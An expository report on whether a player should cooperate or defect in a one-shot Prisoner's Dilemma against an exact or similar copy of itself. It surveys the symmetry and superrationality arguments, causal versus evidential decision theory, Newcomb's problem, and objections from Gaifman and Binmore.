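# Playing the Prisoner's Dilemma Against a Copy of Yourself

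## The game, the copy and the question

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The standard conclusion in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, is that rational players who meet only once will both defect.

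That verdict is harder to accept when the opponent is a copy, meaning that it decides by the same process from the same information. An exact copy always makes the same move as the player, and an imperfect one tends to. Philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about what the player should do. Some conclude that it should cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. Others hold that it should still defect, since nothing it does can change the copy's move.

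### The standard example

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for discovering the game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). They worked at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to think about military strategy. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists.

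In Osborne's *Nash Equilibrium* (2004), the police hold two suspects in separate cells, with enough evidence to convict both of a minor offence but not of the major crime. If both stay quiet, each spends a year in prison. If only one informs, she goes free and the other serves four years. If both inform, each serves three. Staying quiet counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and informing counts as defecting.

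Payoffs are numbers that represent how a player ranks these outcomes. T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, and S (sucker) for cooperating with a defector. Any two-player game of this form in which T > R > P > S is a Prisoner's Dilemma. This report uses Osborne's values, T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, as its standard example. Each cell gives the player's own payoff first.

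| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

One option dominates another if it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If the opponent cooperates, defecting scores 3 and cooperating scores 2. If the opponent defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Defecting is better by one point in both cases, so it dominates. A player can see this from its own payoffs alone, without considering what the opponent wants or how clever the opponent is.

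A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting, so neither of those two outcomes is an equilibrium. From mutual defection, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

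Both tests hold the opponent's move fixed while the player's own move varies. People take this step for granted with an ordinary opponent, but it becomes questionable against a copy.

So far only the order of the payoffs has mattered. Osborne points out that 100, 0 and −2 would represent the same ranking of three outcomes as 3, 2 and 1. The sizes of the payoffs also matter once a player is unsure what the opponent will do and has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one.

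### What the theory assumes about a player

In game theory, a player's payoffs already include everything it cares about in an outcome, including any concern for the other player. This matters especially when the opponent is a copy, since people might well feel some concern for a duplicate of themselves. Osborne sets an exercise that shows how much concern it takes to change the game. Suppose each player values a dollar that goes to the other as much as α dollars of its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 2 + 2α and defecting on a cooperator is worth 3, while cooperating with a defector is worth 3α and mutual defection is worth 1 + α. Defection is dominant only while α is below one half. Anyone who cared about her copy half as much as herself would therefore no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, for a reason unrelated to whether the copies' moves match. So the puzzle has to assume that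 each copy wants the larger payoff for itself, which means that their preferences can conflict even though they are alike.

Game theorists also usually assume that the players know the game and know each other to be rational. In the idealised case this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The dominance argument requires almost none of this, but for some other games even common knowledge may not be enough. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a game with a single Nash equilibrium that players with common knowledge of rationality would not obviously reach. To guarantee that they reach it, it seems, each player must also be able to replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its conclusion.

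That assumption sounds very close to having a copy for an opponent, but the reasoning is different. The textbook player replicates the other's reasoning to predict their move, then picks the best reply to it. Someone who argues for cooperating with a copy lets the prediction of the opponent's move depend on which move the player is considering.

Finally, the players choose independently, which involves several separate conditions. Osborne calls the moves "simultaneous", meaning that neither player knows the other's move when choosing. Neither can influence the other's move, since the suspects sit in separate cells. When players pick their moves with some probability, the usual calculation also treats the moves as statistically independent. If one player cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q, the formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives mutual cooperation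 a probability of p times q.

Players who are exact copies are just as uninformed about each other as ordinary players, and just as unable to influence each other. But the probability of each outcome can no longer be found by multiplying the probabilities of the two moves. Suppose an onlooker thinks the process the copies share is equally likely to produce either move. Multiplying would give each of the four outcomes a probability of one quarter. In fact, the two outcomes where the moves match have a probability of one half each, and the other two have a probability of zero. Much of the dispute about copies is about whether a player should care about this correlation, given that it still cannot influence the other player.

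### Four opponents called copies

A copy can be made of different material from its original. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, allowed the replica to be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or even beads on an abacus, provided that it matches the original in the respects that bear on the decision. How closely the similarity links the two players' moves matters more, and writers use "copy" for at least four kinds of opponent that differ in this respect.

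The strictest case is an exact deterministic replica. A deterministic process always produces the same output from the same starting state and input, so two such players in the same situation must make the same move. In the standard example, they can therefore get only 2 each or 1 each. If their inputs differ, identical code can still produce different moves. For example, a program that learns whether it is "player one" or "player two" could cooperate in one role and defect in the other. Even when the moves are guaranteed to match, that guarantee does not determine whether both players cooperate or both defect.

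Now let both players run the same program, but let each draw its own random numbers. If the program cooperates with probability p, the moves match with probability p² + (1 − p)². With p at 0.9 that comes to 0.82, and with p at 0.5 it is no better than a coin toss. All four cells are possible unless p is 0 or 1. A player who already knows p also learns nothing about the opponent from the way its own draw turns out, because the draws are separate. Lewis noticed the consequence in a footnote: if two people are alike mainly in being apt to choose at random, their likeness gives neither of them a reason to cooperate on anyone's theory. (Programs that share their random numbers too are back with the exact replica.)

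A person who reasons in the same way is a still looser match. Lewis thought that the most readily available replica of anyone is another person in the same predicament, though he granted that such a replica is not very exact. The two moves are no longer guaranteed to match. They match at a rate a, the probability that the opponent makes the same move as the player, given the player's move. The rate must be conditional on the player's move because players can match often even when their choices are independent. If strangers each cooperate nine times in ten, independently, they match 82 percent of the time. But a stranger who cooperates has a 90 percent chance of meeting the same move, and one who defects has a 10 percent chance. Lewis measured reliability by averaging the two conditional figures, which here gives 50 percent, the same as chance. The likeness bears on what to do only when a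 player's move is evidence about the opponent's.

The last candidate is any other rational player, who may share nothing with the first player except being rational. Two rational players with the same information are guaranteed to choose alike only if rationality permits a single answer. Schwarz's textbook describes two friends who want to meet at one of two parties, where meeting at the first is worth 3 to each, meeting at the second is worth 2, and missing each other is worth 0. Even if it is common knowledge that both are rational, they could apparently go to different parties. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, rational players both defect if dominance settles the matter, and both cooperate if some other principle settles it in favour of cooperation. In either case, the claim that they choose alike depends on a theory of what is rational, so an argument that starts from that claim needs further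 support for it.

### The disagreement

The disagreement is sharpest when the copy is exact. One side argues that the player should cooperate, because the two moves will match and mutual cooperation scores 2 while mutual defection scores 1. The other side argues that the player should defect, because the player cannot affect the copy's move and defecting scores one point more whatever that move is. A third response is that the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a single process is making a single choice and two of the four outcomes are impossible.

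The first side need not have overlooked dominance, since everyone agrees that dominance arguments can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass the exam or fail it. Her argument has the same form as the one for defecting, and it is plainly bad, because studying makes passing more likely. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the general rule that the states against which one compares acts must be independent of the acts. The copy's move is causally independent of the player's but statistically tied to it, and two general theories of rational choice differ on which kind of independence dominance requires.

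Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an act should be judged by what it would cause. On this view, the student's argument fails because studying helps cause a pass. But cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate, so the dominance argument holds and the player should defect.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should judge an act by the outcomes it would expect if it learned that it had done the act. A player that learned it had cooperated with an exact copy would expect a payoff of 2, and one that learned it had defected would expect 1. Under EDT, the player should therefore cooperate, whether or not its move influences the copy's.

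The best-known case on which the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. A chooser may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the chooser would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes pays a thousand dollars more whatever the opaque box contains, but those who take only the opaque box can expect to get the million, while those who take both can expect to find it empty. Lewis argued that playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy is the same problem, with the other prisoner's choice in place of the prediction. He thought it rational to take both boxes, and to defect no matter how certain the two prisoners are that they will decide alike.

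### Why only one round

All of this concerns a single round. If the same players meet again and remember what happened, a move in one round can change the opponent's later moves, so even a player who cares only about consequences may have a reason to cooperate. Suppose that after each round of the standard example there is a fixed probability d of another round, and that the opponent cooperates until the first defection and defects from then on. Cooperating throughout brings an expected total of 2/(1 − d). Defecting from the start brings 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + d/(1 − d). Cooperating does at least as well whenever d is one half or more, even against a complete stranger.

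If the players know exactly how many rounds there will be, then by the textbook argument they defect in every round. The last round is the ordinary game, so they defect in it. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. In practice, according to the Stanford entry on the game, people in long series of known length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except near the end. Sophisticated subjects did not defect throughout Flood and Dresher's hundred-round experiment, but John Nash pointed out, while the report was still a draft, that this does not show defecting would be irrational in a single play. Likewise, if two copies cooperated through a long series, that alone would not show whether they did so because they were alike or because each stood to lose by provoking the other.

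## The argument that players who reason alike should cooperate

When the game is played only once, players can't justify cooperating by its effect on later rounds. The oldest suggested reason to cooperate anyway is the symmetry argument. Two rational players face the same problem, so they should reach the same answer, just as two good students do when they work out the same sum separately. Each player can therefore expect the other to choose as it does, and should cooperate, because both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

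Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits the argument to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who put it forward in 1966. According to Howard, Rapoport did not press it strongly and later preferred the metagames of Nigel Howard (a namesake). In a metagame, a player can choose a rule for responding to the other player instead of simply choosing a move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one player's rule is to copy the other's move, and the other's rule is to cooperate with anyone who has that copying rule and defect against everyone else. Both then cooperate, and neither gains by changing its rule alone. But metagames give the players strategies that they lack in the ordinary game, whereas the symmetry argument leaves them with the same two moves. The philosopher Lawrence Davis discussed the symmetry argument in a 1977 article.

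The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter held this view much more firmly. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985) reprints his 1983 column about asking twenty friends to play a one-round game with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. He wanted them to decide by reasoning alone, setting aside morality and guilt. He compared this to arithmetic. If a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both divide 507 by 13, both will get 39 without influencing each other. In the same way, he argued, if reasoning dictates an answer to the dilemma, everyone who reasons well will reach it, because an argument that does not compel every rational thinker is not valid. So either all rational players cooperate or all of them defect, and a player who sees this only has to ask which is better. Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they recognise that the dilemma is symmetric and that the others can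 recognise it too. He thought nearly all of his friends had missed this step.

Hofstadter also denied that a cooperator has to believe in telepathy or strange forms of causation, in a passage a reader quoted in a comment on gwern's post *Hofstadter's Superrationality* (2012). In another passage quoted there, he argued more carefully that if reasoning leads him to cooperate, it will lead everyone else to cooperate too, since he is no different from them as a rational thinker.

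### The argument step by step

With its assumptions written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Both players are rational, and each knows that the other is.
2. The game is symmetric, so both players face the same choice with the same payoffs and the same information.
3. Rationality allows only one move in a given situation.
4. So the two players will make the same move.
5. Each player gets more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection.
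6. So each player should cooperate.

Step 5 is true by definition, since R is greater than P in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Steps 1 and 3 are unnecessary when the other player is an exact copy, because the copy will make the same move whether or not either player is rational. Step 4 would therefore hold even for two copies of a badly written program. Part of step 2 is still needed, because the copies must also receive the same input.

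Facing an exact copy does not support the move from steps 4 and 5 to step 6. Whether ordinary rational players will make the same choice is a separate question from whether making the same choice is a reason to cooperate. A player who knows that it faces an exact copy knows that their choices will match, but that leaves open whether the match is a reason to cooperate.

### Whether rational players must match

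The forum post *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the case for cooperating with a copy of yourself extends to any other rational player. It would make no difference if the copy had another hair colour or liked different food. According to the post, all that matters is that the two players decide about Prisoner's Dilemmas in the same way, which their both being rational is supposed to ensure.

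One problem with this argument is that "rational" does not describe a particular way of deciding. Howard remarks that, without a definition of the word, it is unclear what players know when they know each other to be rational. A commenter on *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that two rational players can have different goals, or can reach their decisions by very different procedures that satisfy the same general requirements. In his example, someone copies a program that everyone agrees is rational and adds one line that makes the copy defect against the original. If the original cooperates with the copy, the copy gets T and the original gets S. The two programs otherwise behave identically, so it is hard to say what makes the copy irrational.

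The post's author answered that the altered program is irrational because its extra line would lead the original to defect as well. That answer assumes the two programs can read each other's code, while the symmetry argument relies only on their similarity. As the commenter said, being able to inspect an opponent and being similar to it are different reasons for cooperating.

Hofstadter's comparison with arithmetic is also weaker than it looks, because a practical problem, unlike a division, may have several acceptable answers. The post's author replies that every rational player will recognise when two options tie for best. That is true, but they can still break the tie in different ways. Hofstadter himself devised a game, the Platonia dilemma, in which everyone loses if they all make the same move. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, makes the related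 objection that assuming a problem has a unique solution is not a reliable way to find one, unless there are independent grounds for the assumption.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, many opponents of the argument agree that rationality allows only one move, which they think is to defect. Mutual defection is just as symmetric as mutual cooperation, so someone who believes that all rational players defect can accept every step up to the fifth. They can agree that the two players will match and that both would be better off if both cooperated, but they reject the conclusion that either player should therefore cooperate.

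### From matching to cooperating

To base a decision on the prediction "We will choose alike," a player also seems to need the claim "If I chose otherwise, so would the other player." The second claim does not follow from the first. Suppose the schoolgirl and the schoolboy both write 39. Their answers match because each gets the sum right, so if she had slipped and written 38, he would still have written 39. Likewise, if two players both defect because each has followed the dominance argument, it does not follow that one of them would have cooperated if the other had.

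Howard mentions two older examples of the same kind of reasoning. The philosopher A. J. Ayer described a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved. His abstaining might be good evidence that he is among the saved, but it comes too late to affect whether he is. The reasoning looks better in the second example, which is about voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, but it would be rational to vote if doing so meant that a large group of like-minded citizens had voted too.

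Hofstadter himself asked his friends whether they would submit a D if all the other players had sent in their answers a week earlier. He thought the delay should make no difference, since the earlier players would have gone through the same reasoning. It also makes no difference to anyone who accepts dominance, because on that view a player could never affect the others' moves.

Collins (2022), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, rejects the symmetry argument. He cites a 1997 chapter by Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green, *Symmetry Arguments for Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, for the argument and its name. His prisoners, Andrea and Bryan, serve a year each if both stay silent, and one who confesses alone goes free. Suppose Andrea plans to stay silent and expects Bryan to do the same. She can then save herself a year by confessing, so Collins concludes that her plan is unstable.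 The two choices are causally independent, so her choice doesn't make it necessary for Bryan to choose the same way.

This is a good reply when Bryan is merely another rational prisoner, but it is less decisive if he is an exact copy of Andrea. If she would switch at the last moment, he would too, so she cannot be the only one who confesses and will never save that year. Collins also objects to making the probability of Bryan's choice conditional on Andrea's, because the two are separate events. But separate events can be correlated, and the choices of exact copies plainly are.

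Even so, Andrea might say after staying silent that she would have done better to confess. Whether she is right depends on what else would have been different if she had confessed. If a stray event in her brain alone had changed her decision, Bryan would still have stayed silent and she would have gone free, but the two would no longer have been exact copies when they chose. If the process they share had been different from the start, Bryan would have confessed too, but this requires a different past. Each possibility changes something that was in fact fixed, and it is not obvious which one a person should consider when deciding what to do.

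Logicians have built formal models that require a choice between these stories. The Stanford entry cites, for example, Bonanno's models, which represent both what the players believe and what would happen if they acted differently. According to the entry, such models reveal subtle assumptions about rationality behind the arguments on each side, but have not ended the disagreement.

A very small model can show one such assumption. Suppose each player is certain that both will make the same move, so it considers only mutual cooperation and mutual defection possible. To judge whether a player's move is rational, the model also needs a rule for what would happen if that player made the other move. The table applies two possible rules to the standard example.

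| Actual outcome | Rule 1: the copy would have switched too | Rule 2: the copy's move would have stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (2 each) | Switching would have paid 1, so cooperating is rational | Switching would have paid 3, so cooperating is irrational |
| Both defect (1 each) | Switching would have paid 2, so defecting is irrational | Switching would have paid 0, so defecting is rational |

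Under both rules, the players have the same beliefs about the actual outcome and are equally certain that their moves will match. Yet cooperation is the only rational move under the first rule, while defection is the only rational move under the second. Being certain that the opponent will make the same move is therefore not enough to show that a player should cooperate.

### Knowing one's own move in advance

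A player that reasons well enough to apply the argument to itself faces a further difficulty. Suppose the argument is sound and the player knows itself to be rational. It can then deduce that both it and its opponent will cooperate. But defecting against a cooperator yields 3 and cooperating yields only 2, so it seems that the player should defect. If that is the rational thing to do, the opponent will also defect, and the player is back where it started. Gaifman describes the first turn of this loop and says that a player who continues around it can end up contradicting itself.

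Even a player that stopped at "I will cooperate" would have trouble explaining why. To show that cooperating is better, it has to say what would happen if it defected, but it already knows that it will not defect. In elementary logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false, so "If I defect, I will get nothing" and "If I defect, I will get a million dollars" would both be true. Conditional probability does not help either. The probability that the copy cooperates, given that the player defects, is the probability of both events divided by the probability that the player defects. If the player is certain that it will not defect, the divisor is zero and the conditional probability is undefined.

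One response is that a player should not know its own move while it is still deciding. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* makes roughly this argument. If Alice knows what Bob will do and knows that she will do the same, she already knows her own move and has nothing left to decide. The author blames the assumption that the players are perfect reasoners who know everything that follows from what they know. Players with limited computing power have to work out what they will do, and they do this by deciding. Until they finish, both moves are still possible for them, so they can compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection in the ordinary way.

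Gaifman cites two philosophers who hold similar views. Isaac Levi argues that nobody can know what they will choose while they are still deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn goes further and says that people should not assign probabilities to their own options. A player who follows Spohn's rule can still calculate the expected payoff of each option, because it depends only on how likely the various results are given that option, not on how likely the player is to choose it.

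Gaifman derives both restrictions from a more general rule he calls the acyclicity principle. He introduces it with a puzzle modelled on the Liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). Adam can take one box and get $10, or take two and get $20. A completely trustworthy man promises him a further $100 if he chooses irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, but if Adam does it to earn the bonus, the choice is rational and he gets no bonus. The same happens if he switches to two boxes for the bonus. Whichever option he picks, he will wish he had picked the other. Gaifman's solution is that Adam should leave the promise out of his deliberations and take the $20.

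Under the principle, a person's reasons for choosing an option can refer to the option, but not in any essential way to the act of choosing it. Gaifman makes one exception, for choices meant to show something to someone else. For example, a man might meet a friend at the airport mainly so that she will know he chose to come.

The principle also restricts the probabilities that a player may use. If a choice does not affect some fact, the player should treat the two as statistically independent. Otherwise the player could use the fact to forecast its own choice. Suppose a player thinks that its opponent is 50 percent likely to cooperate overall, 90 percent likely if the player cooperates, and 10 percent likely if the player defects. Let p be the probability that the player cooperates. Then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) must equal 0.5, so p must be one half. The player has worked out how likely it is to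 cooperate while still deciding whether to, which Gaifman does not allow.

By this standard, he judges Hofstadter's argument circular. The only ground for expecting the moves to match is how two rational players choose, so the reasons for cooperating refer to the player's own choosing. He makes the same objection to twins who tell themselves, "If I choose to cooperate, he very likely will too, for the same reasons." But he accepts a revised version that leaves out the players' reasons. If some facts imply that, whatever one player does, the other is likely to do the same, a player who knew those facts could properly rely on them. That player would no longer be assuming that the two moves are independent.

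Gaifman does not think that similarity alone shows that two players' choices are correlated. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms still land independently. Before accepting that two similar players' choices were correlated, he would want to see the correlation persist through many sequences of rounds, with the results withheld until the end so that the players could not respond to each other.

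The coins are a fair comparison for copies that each draw their own random numbers, but a poor one for an exact replica. An engineer who loads the same deterministic program and the same input onto two computers can be confident, before running either, that the outputs will match. This seems to be the sort of fact that Gaifman asks for, since it can be stated without mentioning anyone's reasons. It is less clear that the player could use it, because the player is the program making the choice, and Gaifman thinks that agents cannot, while deliberating, treat their own choosing as the effect of causes outside their control. However, his principle does not commit him to defection. He recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem when there is a long enough record of one-boxers finding the money.

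### Beliefs that make themselves true

Players who cannot prove in advance that their moves will match may still be able to believe it. Armstrong (2017) examines what follows if they do in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, a paper mainly about agents who may have duplicates or who lose their memories. He defines a "linking" as any restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it.

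Suppose both players in the standard example believe that their moves will match. Each expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both cooperate, which makes the belief true. Now suppose both believe that their moves will be opposite. Each expects 0 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so both defect. Their moves then match, which makes the belief false.

This difference between the two beliefs is real, so a player who expects a match can act on that expectation without undermining it. But this does not single out cooperation, because other beliefs also confirm themselves. Armstrong observes that causal decision theory can likewise be understood as accepting that the other agent will choose as if the two decisions were independent. If both players believe that, both defect, and the outcome does not prove either of them wrong.

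A self-confirming belief also has to be shared. A player that expects a match will cooperate, but an opponent that expects independent decisions will defect and leave the cooperator with 0. Exact copies avoid this risk because they have the same beliefs. Armstrong thinks the arguments for superrationality are strong when agents are identical and this is common knowledge, but fail if the agents differ or do not know they are alike. To cover such cases, he proposes anthropic decision theory, under which an agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same. He recommends it for the gains it makes possible and does not claim it is the ideal theory of rational choice.

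### Choosing the same probabilities

So far the players have chosen between two definite moves. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, extend the argument to mixed strategies. They assume that players who are equally rational and face the same situation will settle on the same strategy, although each makes its own random draw. If both cooperate with probability p, each can expect a payoff of

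p²R + p(1 − p)(T + S) + (1 − p)²P.

Each player then picks the p that maximizes this. Sasidevan and Sinha call the result a co-action equilibrium. In the standard example the formula reduces to 1 + p, so the best choice is p = 1 and both players always cooperate.

A larger temptation can change the answer. With S set to 0, full cooperation is best as long as T is no more than twice R. Above that level, the two players together get more when exactly one of them defects than when both cooperate, so each does better on average by sometimes defecting. If T rises to 6 in the standard example, the best p is two thirds. Each player can then expect about 2.33, compared with 2 from certain cooperation. As T grows without limit, p falls towards one half. This sets co-action apart from the arguments of Rapoport and Hofstadter, which always recommend cooperation. (With the payoffs that Hofstadter gave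 his friends, the two agree, since 5 is less than twice 3.)

Sasidevan and Sinha argue that the usual reasoning behind a Nash equilibrium is inconsistent because it assumes that each player knows the others are just as rational, yet allows one player to change strategy while the others keep theirs. But we can ask whether a player would gain by changing alone without believing that any player will. If T is 6 and the opponent cooperates two thirds of the time, a player still gains by defecting, with an expected payoff of about 4.33, compared with 1.33 for cooperating. A player that treats the opponent's strategy as fixed will therefore defect.

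Co-action rules this out by assuming that the two strategies will be the same and that each player takes this into account when choosing. The formula shows what players should do if that assumption is correct, but it provides no independent reason to accept the assumption. Sasidevan and Sinha present co-action and Nash equilibrium as two extreme benchmarks, and the Nash solution applies to players who are not similar enough. They leave open which benchmark suits a given situation.

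They also try to avoid an objection that the game theorist Ken Binmore made to Rapoport and Hofstadter, that limiting the players to matching outcomes turns their two decisions into a single collective one. They reply that players in a co-action equilibrium can reach all four outcomes. This is true when the players randomize, but only because they do so independently. Both must still use the same probability, so the restriction Binmore objected to now applies to their strategies instead of their moves.

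## Whether a match between copies is still a Prisoner's Dilemma

The symmetry argument assumes that two copies can play a Prisoner's Dilemma, which some people deny. A Prisoner's Dilemma requires two players, conflicting interests, and moves chosen independently. If a pair of copies lacks any of these, cooperating with a copy may be sensible, but we can't conclude anything from that about the Prisoner's Dilemma.

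### When copies share a goal

The dilemma can disappear simply because each copy cares about the other. In Osborne's exercise, defection stopped being dominant once each player valued the other's payoff half as much as its own. If each copy values the other's payoff fully, both want the largest total. Howard adds up the payoffs in the standard example to show what the game then becomes:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
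|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Cooperating now scores 4 instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if the opponent defects. Cooperating is therefore the dominant move in this table, as defecting was in the original. The players don't need to expect their moves to match, because cooperating is better even if the opponent defects. Howard was thinking of biological relatives, whose shared genes benefit from their combined score.

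This result depends on the payoffs as well as on the concern. Cooperation dominates in the summed table only if T + S is less than 2R and more than 2P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some writers include a version of the first condition in the definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it reports no known case of anyone including the second.

If T rises to 6, a single defection brings a total of 6, while mutual cooperation brings only 4. Players who share a goal would then want to make different moves, which exact copies with the same information cannot do. If T stays at 3 and P rises to 1.8 instead, mutual defection totals 3.6 and a single defection totals 3, so even a player who cares only about the total should defect if it expects the other to defect. In both cases the players' interests no longer conflict, but they still have to coordinate.

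A program can also have a goal that isn't about any player's payoff. Suppose two copies of a program both want as many trees as possible in a certain valley. They rank every outcome identically, so no outcome can be best for one and worst for the other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an outcome where only one player defects is best for the defector and worst for the cooperator. These copies therefore cannot be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, however closely their decisions match.

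Copies have opposed interests when their goal contains a word like "me" or "mine". If two copies of a selfish man want the last seat in a lifeboat, both would say "I want the seat", but each wants a different person to get it. Two copies of someone who only wants trees planted would be allies, because they want the same outcome.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* is about how hard it is to imagine truly opposed interests. He thinks the usual story of two prisoners fails because most people would feel some sympathy for a partner who stayed silent. Someone with a sense of fairness may prefer mutual cooperation to defecting on a cooperator, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting on a cooperator has the higher payoff. Yudkowsky compares asking students to pretend to be selfish with asking jurors to pretend they don't know how events turned out.

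In his replacement, four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. Humanity can produce the substance only by working with an agent from another universe, which would use it to make paperclips there and cares about nothing else. The two will never meet again. Each gets one chance to seize an extra share of the substance, but seizing it destroys some of it. The results are as follows:

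| | Agent cooperates | Agent seizes more |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | No lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity seizes more | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

These are the payoffs of the standard example, measured in billions of lives for one side and paperclips for the other. Few people would sacrifice a billion lives to give the agent two paperclips, so most people really do prefer the outcome in which only humanity defects. Yet both sides do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky did not claim that this makes defecting right, and when a commenter agreed that humanity should defect, he replied that he had not said he would defect.

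Replacing humanity with a second paperclip-maker, identical to the first but from a third universe, turns the story into a dilemma between copies. If each counts only the paperclips in its own universe, they are playing the standard example. If each counts the paperclips in every universe, the possible totals are 4, 3 and 2, and they are playing the game in Howard's summed table.

Players who care partly about a copy's reward can still face a Prisoner's Dilemma. A commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* considered players who value a weighted sum of their own reward and the other player's. If each gives its own reward a weight of two thirds and the other's one third, a lone defector would have to receive 6 and the cooperator lose 3 to reproduce the payoffs of the standard example. With equal weights, no set of rewards could reproduce them, because the two players would always agree on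 an outcome's value.

The payoffs already include any affection between the copies, so that affection cannot count again as a reason to cooperate. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, attributes a general rule of this kind to Ken Binmore, who separates modelling a game from analysing it. Modelling includes settling what the players want, and analysing means working out what they will choose.

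### One program and two players

Even if each copy favours itself, the copies may not count as two players. Howard raises this objection to his own proposal, in which a program cooperates when it recognises that its opponent has the same code. Two players running the same program are arguably "effectively the same individual", so a game between them would not be a proper Prisoner's Dilemma.

Howard replies that the two programs need to share only the subroutine, or section of code, that they use to play this game. A more sophisticated program could examine just that section of its opponent's code and cooperate if it matched its own. The rest of the two programs could be very different, and they could even keep records of their past games, as long as they did not consult them when playing this one. Howard compares the shared subroutine to a gene, and concludes that such programs are separate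 individuals, just as human twins are.

Howard's example is a good answer to anyone who thinks the players are one individual because all their code is the same. But someone could accept that the programs are two individuals and still say that a single subroutine makes the decision for both. The example does not refute this narrower objection, since the subroutines still have to be identical for the programs to cooperate.

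A better reply is that two players who decide in the same way are still two players. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno formally defines such a game as a set of players, the strategies open to each, the outcome of every combination of strategies, and each player's ranking of the outcomes. The definition doesn't require the players to decide in different ways. The two paperclip-makers from separate universes meet it because each has its own move and its own ranking.

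People already count copies of a program as separate players in other games. When a chess program plays against itself, White and Black run the same code, but only one side can win. Howard notes that in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, each program played a clone of itself as well as the other entries.

Game theorists sometimes count one person as several players. Bonanno quotes Itzhak Gilboa, who suggests treating a person's future decision as that of a different "agent" of the same person. If a woman who decides on Monday and again on Tuesday can count as two agents, it's hard to see why two machines that receive separate payoffs must count as one because they decide alike.

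The objection is right in some cases. If one computer sends a single output to two terminals, and each terminal enters it as a player's move, only one decision takes place. The situation is different when two computers each run the program and send their own output, because a fault in one could change its move without changing the other's. The two would then receive payoffs of 3 and 0.

### Binmore's argument

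Binmore's objection is about whether the players choose independently. In *Playing Fair* (1994), he considers twins who reason that they are bound to choose alike and should therefore cooperate. If their moves must match, two of the four outcomes in the table are impossible. The twins get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so cooperating is better. Binmore accepts this analysis, but only for a different game with a single chooser. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can make either move whatever the other does, so the dominance argument for defecting still applies.

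Binmore is blunter in his later accounts. In a review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, he calls the argument the "Symmetry Fallacy". He opens *Why all the fuss?* (2015) with the question his mother used to ask when he had been naughty: "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" An obvious answer is that his behaviour will not make everybody else behave the same way.

According to the objection, a supporter of cooperation who assumes that the moves must match is no longer describing a Prisoner's Dilemma. If she drops that assumption, she has to explain why a player should give up the extra point from defecting. Binmore can therefore accept everything she says about perfectly matched twins without changing his mind about two ordinary prisoners.

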